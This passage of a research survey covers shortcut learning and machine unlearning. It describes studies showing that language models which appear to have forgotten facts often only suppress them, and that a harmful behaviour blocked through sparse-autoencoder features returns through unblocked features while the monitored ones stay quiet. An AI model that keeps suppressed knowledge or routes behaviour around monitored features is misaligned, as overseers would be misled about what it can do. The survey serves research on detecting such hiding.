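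Most networks fall in the bottom row. Last-layer retraining and Group DRO count as decoupled on Waterbirds and SpuCoDogs but as restorable on CelebA. The cut-off for the drop in accuracy works badly when accuracy starts low. For example, a network trained with ERM on Waterbirds would count as decoupled from the background under these rules, though it plainly relies on the background.

The size of the effect also depends on the settings. On CelebA, the average drop was 4.2 points with $\beta = 0.25$ and 32.2 with $\beta = 2$, but real photographs may not produce representations as extreme as those with $\beta = 2$. Removing all of the class direction in the first step, instead of half, cut the average drop on CelebA to 1.9 points. Either much of the effect came from damage to the hair-colour signal, or the full correction also removes part of the shortcut. The test uses each picture's true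 label to choose the direction. With the predicted label instead, the average drop on CelebA was 25.5 points, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on knowing the true label.

Passing the test covers only linear directions at one layer. Lu and Ji say that a nonlinear change might still restore the association. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcut learning is spread throughout the network, with early layers contributing mostly to encoding the spurious feature and late layers to losing the core one. A test of the last representation can therefore miss part of the shortcut learning.

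Two further experiments by Lu and Ji help show whether a spurious feature must be removed or can simply be ignored. They first added date stamps to skin-lesion pictures, mostly those of melanoma. Last-layer retraining lost 31.8 points in the test, the clearest drop of any method, so retraining the head does not always stop it from using the feature. They then retrained only the head of the A-NegGrad+ networks on ordinary and amplified representations. On SpuCoDogs, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.6% to 79.2% and fell only to 74.8% under amplification, so a head can learn to ignore a feature that stays in the representation. On CelebA, however, the same retraining lowered ordinary worst-group accuracy from 81.8% to 50.6%.

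### Knowledge that is hidden instead of erased

Research on language models has a more direct way to see whether something is gone, which is to keep training and watch whether it comes back. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, did this with facts about celebrities, which they made two small models forget. They first measured how each neuron contributed to the forgotten answer $y$:

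$$A_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the neuron's activation, and a positive $A_i$ means the neuron makes the answer more likely. Erasing a fact should shrink the positive contributions. In most of the methods Yang and colleagues tested, these shrank less than the negative contributions grew. The neurons that supplied the answer were largely intact, and others had learned to suppress it. Yang and colleagues call the suppressors "spurious unlearning neurons", where "spurious" means that the unlearning is fake, not that the neurons represent a spurious feature.

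They then fine-tuned the models on a tenth of the forgotten questions and tested them on the rest. They used only questions that the models already answered wrongly, so accuracy started at 0%. For Llama 3.2, it rose to between 18% and 68%, depending on which of six existing methods had been used to make the model forget. Fine-tuning on 1,000 unrelated instructions also raised it, to between 14% and 33%, but guessing could explain that increase. Each question had three possible answers, so a model that had forgotten everything and changed its guesses would get about a third right. For the other model, Qwen 2.5, accuracy reached 64% with one method after unrelated training, which guessing can't explain.

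Yang and colleagues limited hiding by adding a penalty that keeps negative contributions from growing, so that the model has to reduce the positive ones. After the same fine-tuning on forgotten questions, Llama 3.2's accuracy was 15% with the penalty, compared with 48% with the method they had built on.

A fact about a celebrity is a different target from a shortcut. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, studied something closer, an unwanted behaviour that a model picks up while learning another task. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on incorrect financial advice, it also gave harmful answers to 40% of unrelated test questions, up from 0%. They compared the model before and after with a sparse autoencoder, and found 20 features at layer 20 of 32 that could both cause the harmful behaviour and repair it. Then they repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes in these features:

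$$\lambda\left[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k)^2\right].$$

Here $z_k$ is a feature's activation, $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in the original model, $K^+$ contains the features that rise as the harmful behaviour appears, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in its harmful direction. After one pass through the data, a strong penalty reduced the harmful behaviour by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad advice, and the models still learned to give the advice.

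The behaviour came back with longer training. After two passes at $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were harmful, though the penalty had stayed near zero throughout. The blocked features were still barely active, so anyone who checked only those would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu investigated where the behaviour came from. Freezing every layer above the blocked one didn't prevent its return, so changes in the later layers weren't necessary. Harmful answers disappeared when they replaced the state at layer 20 with the original model's state for each word generated. The signal must therefore be present by that layer, although the replacement also undid everything else that fine-tuning had changed there. They searched again and found other features at layer 20 that could steer the behaviour, with about 0.6 times the effect of the first set. Blocking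 both sets kept the behaviour lower during long training. This is good evidence that the behaviour returned through features that weren't blocked, so a developer who blocks a feature should test again after each round of training, including for features that weren't on the original list.

### Shortcuts that replace one another

Image networks can show a similar pattern without any further training, because pictures often contain several shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars, in which city cars usually appear on city backgrounds next to objects such as fire hydrants, and country cars on country backgrounds next to objects such as cows. Each cue matches the car 95% of the time. The table shows how far accuracy falls, in points, when one or both cues point the wrong way:

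| Method | Labels it uses | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None in training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |

Giving Group DRO only the background labels more than doubled the accuracy lost to a misleading object, and giving it only the object labels doubled the accuracy lost to a misleading background. Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing one shortcut amplifies the other. They instead train a separate head for each kind of altered picture, and a classifier that weights the heads. This cut the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but the developer must know which kinds of shortcut to expect.

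Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives an explanation that doesn't require the second shortcut to grow. In his linear model, each feature's weight in predicting the label equals its log-odds of being right. Training on pictures with randomized backgrounds, which he calls covering the background, sets the background's weight to zero.

Suppose the car indicates the right answer 90% of the time, the background 95% and the object 85%. Their votes are about 2.20, 2.94 and 1.73. If only the background is misleading, the car's and object's votes together exceed the background's by about 1, and the network answers correctly. Covering the object removes its vote, and the background's vote then exceeds the car's by about 0.75, so the network answers wrongly. Accuracy on these pictures falls because the network has lost a shortcut that helped on them, although the background's vote hasn't changed.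 A growing gap is therefore weak evidence that reliance on the other shortcut has grown.

In the same model, worst-group accuracy never falls as developers cover more shortcuts. When both cues in the example are misleading, covering the object reduces the margin by which the model is wrong from about 2.5 to 0.75. Covering only the background would make the model right on every group, because the car affects the prediction more than the object does. The UrbanCars results fit this, since partial labels reduced the loss on pictures where both cues were misleading, even when they increased one of the other losses.

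Alavi tested the prediction on a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark that matches the label 90% of the time. Covering only the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Covering only the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with only the background covered, 85.8% with only the watermark covered, and 98.2% with both covered. In a test with eight artificial shortcuts, covering four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four could mislead.

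Finding every shortcut automatically remains hard. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested methods that ask a language model to name the spurious feature. On datasets with several shortcuts, these methods did worse than a plain linear classifier with no correction, even when they were given accurate descriptions of the shortcuts.

### What the network has to learn instead

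Even covering every shortcut helps only if the network can use the core feature. In another of Alavi's experiments, networks learned from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small pictures that contained four artificial shortcuts. Training the whole network with all four covered gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%. Refitting only the head of a network already trained with the shortcuts gave 19.0%, because that network had never learned to represent the animals well.

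Dolgova and colleagues prove that this can happen to unlearning in general. They construct data with an easy shortcut and a harder XOR feature. The harder feature predicts the correct label in most examples and the opposite label in a small group with larger inputs, so the two effects cancel. Training on all the data produces a network that uses only the shortcut. Retraining without the small group, however small it is, produces a network that relies mainly on the harder feature and makes negligible use of the shortcut. To match the retrained network, an unlearning method has to build a feature that the original network never had.

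Two common methods fail to match the retrained network here. One trains on random labels for the examples to be forgotten, and the other adds ordinary training on the remaining data. If the small group makes up 5% of the data, both end with the shortcut 9.5 times as strong as a key component of the harder feature, while in the retrained network this ratio goes to zero. Gradient ascent on the examples to be forgotten eventually succeeds but can take almost as long as retraining. The construction is artificial, but it shows that subtracting features from a network isn't always enough.

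Their experiments test whether real unlearning methods produce the same features that retraining would produce. They trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, then used eight unlearning methods to remove 20 of the classes and compared the results with networks retrained on the other 80. Most methods did well on the usual measures of forgetting, but none came close to the retrained features on pictures from the removed classes. Some networks had hardly changed, and others had changed a great deal in the wrong direction.

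Both concerns about retained features showed up when Dolgova and colleagues froze these representations and trained new heads. On flower recognition, the retrained networks reached 90.3% and influence unlearning, which left the features almost as they were, reached 89.7%. Random labelling, which disturbed the features most, reached only 75.5%, so careless removal can destroy features that other tasks need. When the new heads instead learned from the remaining data and half of the forgotten pictures, networks whose features were further from those of the retrained networks generally behaved less like the retrained networks. The original network and the one from influence unlearning formed a separate cluster, which fits the idea that retained features make forgotten classes easy to recover.

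Changing the features directly gave stronger evidence than these correlations. One method, SalUn, regained most of the lost accuracy on flowers when given the features that retraining would have produced, but not when given random ones. Also removing the extra features made it behave more like a retrained network after relearning. These experiments deleted whole classes, so they don't measure how often a suppressed background returns.
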